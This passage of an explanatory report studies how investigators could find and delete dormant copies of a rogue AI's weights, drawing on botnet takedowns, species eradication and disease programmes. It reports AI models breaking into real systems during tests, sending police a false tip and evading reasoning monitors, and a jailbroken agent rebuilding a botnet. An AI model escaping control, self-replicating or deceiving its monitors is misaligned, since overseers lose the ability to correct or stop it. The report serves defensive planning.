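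Another TV-box botnet, XCPE, included more than 1.3 million devices when Google and its partners shut down its servers in autumn 2026. Deleting its main program does not clean a box, because the malware reinstalls itself from protected storage after a restart (Help Net Security, *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it*, 2026). Google blamed the company that made many of the boxes. Google's researchers wrote in *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* that lasting disruption would require continued action against the servers.

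### Why infections survived

The figures below do not all measure the same thing, so they cannot be turned into comparable success rates.

| Malware | Size | What defenders did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Over 5 million computers around 2010 | Cut off the operators and notified some owners | Nearly 1 million after six years |
| Emotet | Over 1.6 million computers | Sent an uninstall program | New version seven months later |
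| PlugX | 90,000–100,000 addresses a day | Cleaned about 4,258 US computers and networks, and sent programs to 5,539 addresses in a French-led campaign | Unplugged drives and computers in countries that did not act |
| BADBOX | 74,000 devices, then over 10 million | Disrupted successive versions | Version 3.0 in 2026 |

The right response depends on why the software survived. PlugX survived on drives that no remote command could reach, so investigators could only persuade owners to check their drives or wait for someone to use them. Investigators could reach Conficker's victims through internet providers, but many owners did nothing. When owners don't act, a legal order or automatic cleaning would help, but a more accurate scan would not.

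If the operators remain free, they can rebuild the network faster than defenders can clean it. *Sality Botnet Linked to 11 Million IPs Disrupted After 23 Years* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operator of Sality, another Windows botnet, kept it going for 23 years before American and European authorities cut off the infected computers in 2026. Arresting one group may not help the owners of vulnerable devices either. Shortly after US authorities dismantled the RapperBot botnet in 2025, Aisuru grew from about 50,000 machines a day to almost 200,000 within days. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Aisuru took over some of the devices RapperBot had lost.

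Published source code lets people with no connection to the original operators start again, and public weights create the same problem. Someone released the code of Mirai, a botnet of cameras, routers and similar devices, in 2016. Poireault (2026) reported in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* that criminals were still building on it ten years later.

### Do these results apply to model weights?

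In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers self-replicating AI a less novel threat than it seems. This is reasonable for active agents that spread by hacking, since they would exploit many of the same neglected devices as botnets. But dormant copies differ from malware in ways that make some parts of a cleanup easier and others much harder.

The size of the weights helps defenders. Malware can fit on almost any device, but Tom's Hardware pointed out that the models that could complete Anthropic's replication test were too large for cheap consumer hardware. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, Anthropic estimated that a fleet the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, with the combined computing power of at most about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs. At 15 TV boxes per copy, as in Anthropic's test, 133,000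 copies would take about 2 million boxes.

Splitting a model across 15 machines also makes each copy fragile. Suppose defenders clean 37% of the machines at random, the same share that Conficker lost in a typical year. The chance that all 15 machines holding a given copy survive is 0.63<sup>15</sup>, or about 0.1%, so only about 130 of the 133,000 copies would remain complete. But an active agent could combine pieces from different damaged copies. If equal numbers of each piece survived, it could reassemble about 84,000 working models. This is another reason to stop active agents before cleaning up dormant copies.

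A dormant copy also can't infect anything by itself. Mozi lasted because infected devices kept attacking others, while dormant weight files multiply only if a person, a program or an active agent copies them. Restarting a dormant copy is harder than restarting PlugX because it takes suitable software and enough computing power, whereas someone can set off PlugX just by opening an infected drive. This makes an accidental restart less likely but does little to stop a person or agent that intends to run the model.

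Defenders' biggest disadvantage is that a dormant copy does not contact a server. Sinkholes produced most of the infection counts above, and PlugX's deletion command worked only because infected computers were still contacting a server. Searchers would have no similar list of machines with stored weights. If a captured agent's software has a fixed control address, searchers should take over that address and keep it running for years, since a restarted copy of the same software might contact it. An agent with different software, or without any of the old addresses, would not be detected this way.

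Defenders could partly compensate by using the automatic tools that already run on people's computers. Antivirus companies could distribute hashes of the stolen weights, so that a cleanup would not depend on owners responding to a letter. This would still miss copies on disconnected drives and copies that had been encrypted or altered.

An AI may also react to a cleanup. Human operators already do this, as Kimwolf's new address system shows, but they need time to notice a problem and rewrite their programs. In March 2026 a criminal used Google's Gemini AI agent to move a botnet's control server after security software began blocking the old connection. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reported that the agent fixed several errors itself and finished the initial move in six minutes. The botnet had only eight hacked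 computers, and the agent was following a migration guide it had prepared earlier on the criminal's instructions.

Patching one flaw is also less effective against malware that can choose another. Nicolas Papernot, who led the team that built the experimental AI worm, told AFP that defenders used to be able to stop a worm by fixing the particular flaws it exploited. He said an AI-driven worm can also exploit reused passwords and badly configured databases, which no software update fixes (*Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, The Standard). Only agents that are still active can adapt this way, not dormant copies.

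Botnet cleanups also have an easier goal than deleting every copy of a rogue AI. An operator who wants to flood a website with traffic needs thousands of machines, so cleaning 99% of a million-device botnet removes most of its power even though 10,000 infections remain. But if a search finds 99 of 100 complete copies of a rogue AI, the last one still contains the whole model.

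## How long must the search continue after the last active agent is gone?

The length of the search depends on how likely a copy was to survive the shutdown, how likely a sweep is to find an existing copy, and how much storage the searchers cannot examine. With the example figures below, 20 empty sweeps bring the chance of a surviving copy under 1% if the searchers can reach every hiding place. If there is a one-in-five chance that a surviving copy is out of reach, that chance never falls below about 64%, however many sweeps find nothing. It therefore makes sense to sweep intensively for a year or more and then permanently run checks that take little effort.

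### What an empty sweep shows

Biologists face a similar problem when they try to clear rats from an island or a weed from farmland. *Invasive species eradication* (Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley, 2023) reviews how managers decide that a species has gone. Many use a rule of thumb, such as two years without a detection for animals or three to five years for weeds. Waiting helps because survivors usually breed and become easier to find. A dormant copy doesn't multiply, so a year without searching gives investigators almost no new evidence beyond the fact that nobody has visibly restarted one.

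Ramsey and colleagues recommend updating the probability after each search instead. For weight copies, this requires P, the chance that a copy survived when the last agent stopped, and q, the detection probability of one sweep. The inputs in the worked examples below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for a rogue AI.

Suppose the chance P that a copy survives is 0.9, and the chance q that one sweep finds a surviving copy is 0.3. In 1,000 such cleanups, a copy survives in 900. One sweep finds it in 270 of those and misses it in 630. The sweep also finds nothing in the 100 cleanups where no copy survives. That makes 730 empty sweeps, 630 of which missed a copy, so the chance that a copy survives after an empty sweep is still about 86%.

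Each further sweep multiplies the number of missed copies by 0.7 and leaves the 100 clean cases unchanged. After n empty sweeps, the chance that a copy survives is

P(1 − q)<sup>n</sup> / [P(1 − q)<sup>n</sup> + 1 − P]

With these inputs, 19 sweeps leave the chance just above 1%, and 20 bring it down to 0.7%.

The formula assumes that only one copy is left. Ramsey and colleagues normally assume the same about animals, because a single survivor is the hardest to detect. If five copies were stored in separate places, a sweep with the same q would find at least one 83% of the time.

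### Copies that no sweep can reach

Some copies will be in places that no sweep covers, such as encrypted files. Let u be the chance that a surviving copy is in such a place. The term P(1 − q)<sup>n</sup> then becomes P[u + (1 − u)(1 − q)<sup>n</sup>] in both parts of the formula. As n grows, the part that depends on sweeping shrinks to nothing, and the result approaches

Pu / (Pu + 1 − P)

With u = 0.2, this is 0.18 / 0.28, or about 64%.

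The formula also assumes that each sweep is independent of the last, but a hash scan gives the same result every time it reads the same file. If it missed a copy on Monday because someone had altered the weights, it will miss that copy again on Tuesday. A repeat scan counts as a new sweep only if something has changed. For example, the searchers might have added a fingerprint, recovered a key or gained access to another provider, or someone might have plugged in a drive that was disconnected last time.

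Even when every copy is within reach, some are harder to find than others. The last column of the table shows the case where half of all possible copies are easy to find (q = 0.5) and half are hard (q = 0.1), so the average is still 0.3.

| Empty sweeps | All reachable, q = 0.3 | One-fifth out of reach | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| 5 | 60% | 75% | 74% |
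| 10 | 20% | 67% | 61% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 64% | 35% |
| 40 | Under 0.01% | 64% | 6% |

Empty sweeps quickly rule out the easy hiding places, so any copy that remains is probably in a hard one. In the mixed case, it takes 58 sweeps to bring the chance that a copy remains below 1%, nearly three times as many as the simple formula gives.

With P at 0.9, the searchers could never get below 1% unless u were under about 1 in 900. They could not credibly claim a value that low while some countries refuse to cooperate and large amounts of encrypted data remain unread.

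### Getting better inputs

Good records can lower P before the first sweep. Ramsey and colleagues compare two islands where managers put out poison for rats, one with complete coverage and one with large gaps. If equally thorough surveys then find no rats on either island, managers should be more confident that the first is free of them. Complete transfer logs can help in a similar way in an AI cleanup. Suppose they show that at most two copies left the developer, and investigators have traced and deleted both, so that P is 0.1 instead of 0.9. If everything is within reach, seven empty sweeps then bring the chance below 1%. With u = 0.2, the lower limit falls from 64% to about 2%.

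Island managers can also learn from past eradication attempts. Ramsey and colleagues cite a database of more than 1,550 attempts on islands, of which 1,081 succeeded. Nobody has a comparable record for AI weights, so P would have to come from expert judgement.

The searchers can estimate q, the chance that one sweep finds a given copy, by hiding test files. If a sweep finds 15 out of 50, the best estimate is 0.3, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.44. Lowering the probability that a copy remains from 90% to below 1% would take 33 sweeps that find nothing if q is 0.19, and 12 if it is 0.44. The test files should include altered, compressed and split models, or the estimate of q will be too high.

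The chance of wrongly declaring an area clear also grows with the number of areas searched. If managers declare each of ten zones clear at 95% confidence, Ramsey and colleagues calculate a 40% chance that at least one declaration is wrong. With 50 hosting providers, the chance would be 92% if the errors were independent. To be 95% sure that all 50 were clear, searchers would need about 99.9% confidence in each. New Zealand's programme against cattle tuberculosis declares zones free of the disease in possums at 95% confidence, and managers expect it to re-emerge in up to 5% of those zones, according to *Roll-Back Eradication of Bovine Tuberculosis (TB) From Wildlife in New Zealand*. They can treat a zone again if that happens, but a restarted AI might copy itself elsewhere before anyone responded.

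### When another sweep costs more than it is worth

A target such as 1% is arbitrary because it ignores both the cost of searching and the damage a missed copy could do. *Optimal eradication* (Regan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2006) takes an economic approach to invasive plants. It treats certainty as unattainable, because surveys miss plants and seeds can survive in the soil, so its rule is to stop searching when the expected cost of continuing exceeds the expected benefit.

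A simple version of this trade-off for weight copies needs one more input, p, the chance that a surviving copy lasts until the next sweep. A copy might disappear in the meantime because its disk fails or its owner wipes the machine. The chance that a copy both lasts and escapes detection through one sweep is r = p(1 − q), and through n sweeps it is r<sup>n</sup>. If C is the cost of an escape, measured in sweeps, the searchers should choose n to minimise

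n + C r<sup>n</sup>

The first term is the cost of the sweeps, and the second is the expected damage from a missed copy. Their sum is smallest near n = ln(C × ln(1/r)) / ln(1/r). With p = 0.95 and q = 0.3, r is 0.665. The table also shows the result for a less effective sweep.

| Cost of an escape | Sweeps needed if q = 0.3 | Sweeps needed if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sweeps | 20 | 47 |
| 1 million sweeps | 32 | 76 |
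| 1 billion sweeps | 49 | 120 |

At q = 0.3, assuming that an escape would do 100 times as much harm adds only 12 sweeps, while reducing q to 0.1 more than doubles the number of sweeps. People who disagree enormously about how much harm a rogue AI might do could therefore still arrive at similar search plans, so it is more useful to spend time measuring q than estimating the harm.

In *Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant*, Sakamoto, Kumagai and Goka (2017) applied a cost rule of this kind at two sites in Tokyo, where crews set sticky traps every month. They valued an escape at about 60 months of monitoring at one site and 88 at the other. Expected cost was lowest when monitoring stopped 12 months after the last sighting at the first site and 10 months after at the second, when the ants were 95% likely to be gone. Varying the cost of an escape from 25 to 200 months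 of monitoring moved the stopping date by only five months. Continuing until the ants were 99% likely to be gone raised the expected cost by 24% at the first site and 21% at the second. They recommended the 99% threshold anyway, because monitoring was cheap and the cost of an escape was hard to predict. Both reasons would apply to automatic checks for a stolen model.

The choice of statistical method can matter more than the costs. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* (Rout and McCarthy, 2008) used the same bitterweed data as Regan and colleagues but calculated the chance of survival differently. Its method required 11 years of empty surveys, compared with 3 in the earlier work. Searchers should therefore try several methods before committing to a date.

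A stopping rule shows when further sweeps are no longer worth the effort, which may be long before the danger has passed. Suppose that copies never decay (p = 1), preventing an escape is worth the effort of 10,000 sweeps, and a fifth of surviving copies are out of reach. The best number of sweeps is then 22. The effort of those sweeps plus the remaining expected harm from reachable copies is equivalent to about 25 sweeps, but the copies out of reach add expected harm equivalent to 2,000. A legal agreement or a recovered key that halved the unreachable share would be worth 1,000 sweeps. After the first 20 or so sweeps, the searchers should put most of their effort into gaining access to new places.

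### Estimating unseen copies from two searches

If a rogue AI has left many copies, two teams can use capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, to estimate how many copies both teams have missed.

Suppose one team finds 40 copies. Another team, working independently, finds 30, and 24 of these are also on the first team's list. The second team has therefore found 24 of 40 known copies, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all copies, its 30 finds imply a total of

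40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two teams have found 46 different copies (40 + 30 − 24) out of an estimated 50, so about 4 remain unseen. Chance alone could make the true number of unseen copies anything from zero to about nine. Both teams have to finish searching before anyone deletes the files, because the second team cannot find a copy that the first has removed. Freezing the copies in place makes it possible to wait.

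Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If another 50 copies were encrypted and neither team could read them, the three counts would be the same and the formula would still give 50, when the real total was 100. A partial blind spot has a similar effect. Suppose there are 100 copies, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each copy in one half and only a 10% chance for each copy in the other half. On average, each team finds 45 copies, and about 32.5 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 62, with about 5 unseen, but more than 42 are actually unseen.

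For example, two nodes monitoring the peer-to-peer network IPFS recorded more of the same peers than independent nodes would have, so capture–recapture would have estimated the network at about 74% of its actual size.

This error is smaller if the teams use different methods. One might scan storage for hashes and fingerprints while the other follows transfer logs and captured agents' records. But if the teams split up the places to search, they will find few of the same copies and the estimate will be too high. The estimate is also of little use after a small leak, because the overlap between two short lists is mostly luck.

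### Anthropic's transcript searches

Searchers can miss something even when they own every file, as Anthropic's searches of its own records in 2026 show. The company was looking for tests in which Claude had broken into real systems, not for stored weights, but it also had to decide when to stop searching.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July. It examined 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, found three incidents by the next day, and published them on 30 July. In August, preparing transcripts for the outside evaluator METR led its staff to another set of runs with internet access. The original scan had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed this set. Anthropic scanned the missing transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Rereading the original 141,006 runs would not have revealed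 this incident, because it was not among them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

Finding all four again is encouraging, but four incidents is a small test. A search that detects only half of all incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time, and the searchers already knew what these four looked like. Claude might also miss the same things when reviewing Claude's transcripts that it missed when producing them. Anthropic tested a separate set of monitors that read the model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as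 simulated.

More cases came to light in the autumn. On 28 September Anthropic discovered that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip on 18 July, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic considered this and the other new cases much less serious, so they do not contradict the result of the wider scan. But they show that an empty result applies only to what the searchers were looking for. A search for complete weight files could likewise miss a model that had been split into pieces.

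Anthropic could read every transcript without needing anyone's permission. A search for dormant copies has to cover other people's storage, so its first pass is likely to miss more.

### How long an unattended copy stays usable

A copy that nobody maintains will eventually become unreadable. How soon depends mostly on where it is stored, and the periods below are only a rough guide.

| Where the copy is | What usually ends it | Rough time |
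|---|---|---|
| Free personal account | The provider deletes inactive accounts | Two years at Google |
| Paid cloud account | Payments stop and the provider closes the account | Months (Amazon deletes a closed account's data after 90 days) |
| Hacked computer | The owner wipes or replaces it | About 37% a year, if Conficker is a guide |
| Hard disk in constant use | Mechanical failure | About 1–2% of disks a year |
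| Unplugged solid-state drive | Memory cells lose their charge | About a year for a worn-out drive, much longer for a new one |
| Tape in controlled storage | The tape decays, or nobody has a drive that can read it | Up to about 30 years |

These differences affect the stopping rule. With monthly sweeps, p = 0.95 means 46% of copies disappear each year, somewhat faster than Conficker infections did. For a cloud account that somebody keeps paying for, p is almost exactly 1, because the provider replaces failed disks and keeps spare copies of the data.

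Waiting is also much less effective against many copies than against one. If copies on hacked computers disappear at Conficker's rate, each has about a 1% chance of lasting ten years. But if there were 100 copies at the start, there is a 63% chance that at least one lasts that long.

If the keys to the encrypted copies existed only in the running agents' memory, stopping the agents may have made all of those copies useless. Investigators couldn't count on this, since a key is only a few dozen characters long and could be saved in any text file or written on paper.

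Outdated software is a weaker barrier to reviving a copy. In 2023 llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models, switched to the GGUF format and stopped loading older files, but people could convert those files or run an earlier version of the program. A secret model may be harder to revive. It might have an architecture that no public program supports, and it needs its own tokeniser, which turns text into the numbered tokens the model works with. Someone with only the weights would have to reconstruct the missing parts. That could take a skilled programmer considerable effort, but the job gets easier as AI coding tools improve.

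### Cheaper hardware and better defences

While a copy sits on a disk, the cost of running it usually falls. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, a model that costs $100 an hour to run today would cost about $6 an hour in ten years. A small group or an individual might then be able to restart a copy that only a large company could restart today.

A dormant copy may become less dangerous as defences improve. System owners will fix many of the flaws it could exploit, and newer models may surpass it, as Claude Opus 4.6 far outperformed Opus 4 in Palisade's replication tests. Once freely available models are more capable than the stolen one, a criminal has little reason to revive it.

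But this decline isn't guaranteed. The Mozi botnet was still spreading in 2025 by exploiting old flaws. Whoever restarts an old model can also retrain it or give it newer tools. Safeguards that developers add to their own services would not cover a copy running elsewhere. For example, Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its 2026 incidents, but those monitors run on Anthropic's systems.

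Developers can test the net effect of these changes by running the original model in isolation against up-to-date defences every year or so. If the likely harm from an escape has fallen tenfold, the stopping rule requires about six fewer sweeps at q = 0.3. That is a reason to search less often, but permanent checks can take so few resources that they are worth running even when the danger is much smaller.

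### From intensive sweeps to permanent checks

The schedule below uses the illustrative results for q = 0.3. Its first two stages add up to 32 empty sweeps, the result for an escape that would cost as much as a million sweeps.

| Stage | Work | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive | A full sweep every week | After 20 empty sweeps in a row, and once the backups of every deleted copy have expired |
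| Reduced | A full sweep every month, adding a new method or place each time | After 12 more empty sweeps |
| Permanent | Automatic checks, plus one full sweep a year | No planned end |

Twenty weekly sweeps take less than five months, but some providers keep backups for six, so the intensive stage would often run a little longer. If q turns out to be below 0.3, both early stages need more sweeps.

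The permanent checks use tools the searchers have already built. Cooperating providers and antivirus programs can check new files against the developer's hashes, crawlers can look for torrents of the weights, and defenders can keep control of the rogue agents' old web addresses. The developer should give its hashes, fingerprints and search records to a second organisation so the checks can continue if it closes.

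Anthropic made a similar change from one-off searches to continuous checks in its test environments. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Investigators should restart the full search if a routine check turns up a stored copy, or if a new active agent is running the same weights and they can't trace it to a copy they already knew about. If the stored copy was in a place that 20 earlier sweeps had covered, they also need to reconsider q, the chance that a single sweep finds a given copy. With q at 0.3, the chance of missing a copy 20 times in a row is only 0.08%, so they have probably overestimated how well their sweeps work.

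If new evidence reveals a gap in earlier sweeps, like the transcripts that Anthropic missed, investigators should search whatever was left out and then check for other gaps with the same cause. If they recover a key or a provider starts to cooperate, they need to search only the storage this opens up, because earlier results from other places are still as reliable as before. Some of this evidence may come from other companies. In October 2026 the Trump administration said it was requiring AI companies to notify parties affected by security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. A company that receives such a notice could check its storage for weights while the relevant logs still exist.

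## Is removing every copy a realistic goal?

Investigators have a realistic chance of removing every copy if they learn of the leak early, only a few copies left the developer, and nobody has published the weights. With 100 copies, even a cleanup that has a 99% chance of finding each one will probably miss at least one. Investigators can instead accept that some copies will survive and make them hard to revive, but they have to keep doing so for as long as any copy lasts.

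### What disease programmes mean by eradication

Health officials have long disagreed about what "eradication" means. A paper published by CDC, the US public health agency, lists several older definitions, from the extinction of a pathogen to the end of its spread within one area. The table's middle column summarises the terms used by the Carter Center, a non-profit that runs disease programmes. The last column gives a rough equivalent for a rogue AI.

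| Term | Meaning for a disease | Equivalent for a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Fewer cases, with continuing effort | Revivals are rare and short |
| Elimination | No infections in a particular area | No active agents in one country |
| Eradication | No infections anywhere, permanently, so the effort can end | No active agents anywhere, permanently |
| Extinction | The pathogen no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | No copies anywhere |

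Smallpox and rinderpest, a cattle disease, are the only infectious diseases the world has eradicated. Neither virus is extinct, because laboratories kept samples. Leaving no usable copy of a rogue AI anywhere is as demanding as making a virus extinct.

### Forgotten smallpox and counted rinderpest

The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. The disease returned the following year, when stored virus from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected two people and killed one of them. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, the remaining official stocks went to two sites (*International Animal Health*), one in the United States and one in Russia.

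In July 2014 a scientist found six more vials in a cardboard box in a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health. They dated from about the 1950s, and virus from two of them could still grow. Nobody had hidden them, and they were on government property, but they had been missing from the official inventory for more than 30 years.

Rinderpest is a more useful comparison because the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) have spent 15 years tracking the remaining virus material. They declared the disease eradicated in 2011. *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* (Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2022) reports that 44 laboratories in 35 countries said they had virus material in 2011. By 2021 the number had fallen to 14 institutes in 12 countries. In 2025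 WOAH counted 12 institutions, including eight that it and FAO had inspected and approved. The number of known holders therefore fell by 30 in the first ten years and by only two in the next four.

WOAH's draft resolution *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material* (2026) lists the eight approved facilities, two in Japan and one each in China, Ethiopia, France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each must keep an up-to-date inventory, report annually, pay for regular inspections and audits, and get permission before sending virus to another institute. Under the draft, the facilities should eventually destroy everything except vaccines and the materials for making them.

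Some scientists worried that destroying old rinderpest samples would lose genetic information, so facilities now sequence the virus's genome first. Britain's Pirbright Institute led the first of these projects and destroyed its archive in 2019. The archive held most of the world's remaining samples, according to Drovers' *UK Destroys Remaining Samples of Rinderpest Virus*. WOAH (2024) reported that an expert committee had unanimously backed a similar project at the French research centre CIRAD. By 2025, France had destroyed all its rinderpest material except its vaccines.

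A drawback of sequencing is that scientists can now rebuild the virus from its sequence fairly easily, according to WOAH. An AI developer can avoid this problem by keeping hashes of the weights, although it may still want one well-guarded original for making new fingerprints.

The rinderpest inventory also has weaknesses. Budke and colleagues interviewed representatives of 11 of the 14 institutes, and several directors did not know exactly what virus material they had stored. Two of the six unapproved institutes had no plans to destroy or transfer their material. One approved facility found rinderpest in a sample of a related virus that infects sheep and goats. The contamination probably happened in the late 1990s, when staff were working with both viruses. A list of the facility's rinderpest samples would not have included that one. Similarly, someone might merge part of a rogue AI's weights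 into another model, where a search by file name would miss them.

Progress with rinderpest has been slow, even though laboratories had little reason to hide the virus and needed freezers and trained staff to keep it. A thief has strong reasons to hide stolen weights and can copy them onto an ordinary disk, so removing the last few copies could take a long time, even with widespread cooperation.

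### Why many copies make full removal so hard

Let q be the chance that the whole cleanup, rather than a single sweep, finds and deletes a given copy. If there are N copies and each is found or missed independently, the chance of removing them all is

q<sup>N</sup>

| Copies | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 | q = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
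| 1,000 | Almost zero | 0.004% | 37% |

If investigators have a 0.99 chance (q) of removing each of 100 copies, they miss one on average, so the cleanup usually fails. To have a 95% chance of removing all 100, they would need q to be about 0.9995.

More sweeps can raise q, but only for copies within reach. If each sweep independently finds 30% of the reachable copies that remain, 13 sweeps find 99% of them and 20 find 99.9%. But if each copy has a one-in-five chance of being somewhere that no sweep covers, q cannot rise above 0.8 however often investigators search, and the chance of removing all ten copies in a set of ten is at most 11%. For a 90% chance of removing all 100 copies in a set of 100, each copy's chance of being out of reach could be no more than about one in 1,000.

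In practice, the chances of finding different copies would not be fully independent. If an agent had encrypted them all with the same key, recovering that key might expose every one. In the extreme case, investigators find either all the copies or none. The chance of finding them all is then q, the chance of finding any given copy, however many there are, but a failure leaves all of them in place. Anyone trying to preserve a model would therefore do better to store its copies in different ways and in different countries.

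### When full removal is plausible

The conditions below are a guide rather than a tested rule, since nobody has publicly reported completing such a cleanup.

| Condition | Full removal plausible | Full removal unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that left the developer | One or two | Dozens or more |
| Discovery of the leak | Within hours or days | After months |
| Transfer logs | Complete and protected from tampering | Missing or altered |
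| Size of the weights | Several terabytes | A few gigabytes |
| Publication | Weights never public | Anyone can download them |
| Active agents | All stopped | Some still making copies |

Whether the weights have been published matters most, because investigators cannot recall a file that strangers have already downloaded. If the model is still secret, the outcome depends on both the file's size and how early the developer discovers the transfer. A 2.5 TB file takes about 56 hours to send at 100 megabits per second, so a developer that notices within a day could interrupt the transfer before a complete copy has left. A 13.5 GB file takes 18 minutes on the same connection.

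Good logs narrow down how many copies could exist and show investigators where to look first. If the logs lead to two servers, and investigators have a 95% chance of removing the copy on each, they have about a 90% chance of removing both. A thief who still has one copy can publish it at any time, so investigators have good reason to act fast even when the leak looks small.

### Could a rogue AI become too widespread to shut down?

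In 2024, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes argued in METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* that authorities might find it impractical to shut down rogue agents spread across many hidden groups of machines. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, also thinks shutdown could become impractical once a model can copy itself to many computers.

In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers similarly argued that an AI spread across household devices would have "no centralized point to shut off". They expect some agents to end up outside human control, but say this prediction goes beyond their experiments, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" within a year.

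Other experts doubt that the danger is so close. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's report and did not think running a small model on cheap TVs amounted to a security crisis. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) also reports the objection that models are too big to move efficiently and would lack the computing power to operate on their own. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the report was better read as a hypothetical than a forecast, and said the likelihood was unknown but not zero. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's experiments did not show a model spreading through commercial data centres.

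METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside AI companies could already start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust against security and monitoring. That supports the sceptics for early 2026, but METR expected robustness to increase substantially in the following months.

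The assessment depended on the companies' cooperation. They could withhold non-public information or drop out without METR disclosing that they had. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor particularly relevant, though it stood by its conclusions.

Many security specialists see the 2026 incidents as a failure to take ordinary precautions rather than a sign of a new kind of threat. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* partly supports this view, arguing that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in but that companies will need better ones as agents improve. It expresses cautious optimism that controls can keep up if companies and governments invest in them.

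This disagreement is mostly about active agents. A dormant copy doesn't need to move or use any computing power, so the sceptics' practical objections don't rule out its existence. But whether those objections hold does affect how many copies investigators would have to remove. If models remain hard to move and run, a leak may stay small enough for investigators to remove every copy, but agents that can spread easily could produce hundreds before anyone has finished identifying the model.

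### Would extreme measures reach stored copies?

In RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three drastic responses to a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. The United States might be able to carry out each of them alone and at short notice. Vermeer finds none of them reliable against active agents, and all three would be worse at removing dormant copies.

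One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless, metal-clad building would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside. Devices attached to long cables are the most vulnerable because the cables pick up more energy.

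An unplugged drive is therefore a poor target. Even if the pulse damaged a hard disk's electronics, the data on its magnetic platters would probably survive, and an optical disc has no electronics to damage. The pulse would also threaten the power grid and the computers that investigators need for the search. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack.

Another option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

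- **Disrupt routing.** The major network companies could withdraw the information that directs traffic between networks. The United States would need control of many companies outside its territory.
- **Shut down the root name servers.** These support the system that turns web addresses into numerical ones. American organisations run most of them, but saved records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly.
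- **Disconnect cables and exchange points.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. The internet has too many other connections for a complete physical shutdown.

A shutdown might slow the copying, but it would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI, as Vermeer writes of the routing attack, because stored files would still be there when the connections returned. During the shutdown, investigators would lose their crawlers, their remote scans and their easiest way to contact hosting companies.

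The remaining option is to release other AI tools against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread between computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. They could make the rogue AI harder to restart but would not delete a dormant file. A "hunter/killer AI" would break into infected machines and remove the rogue AI. It could delete dormant copies on those machines if it could recognise them, but it couldn't reach an unplugged drive or read a well-encrypted file without the key.

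Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other options but highly speculative. A hunter AI might need so much independence to defeat the rogue AI that humans could lose control of the hunter too, leaving them with a second self-spreading AI to remove.

Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, because the paper deals only with a global emergency. The lack of a reliable worldwide weapon is therefore no reason to stop trying to delete leaked copies that investigators have traced to a few servers.

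### Managing copies that survive

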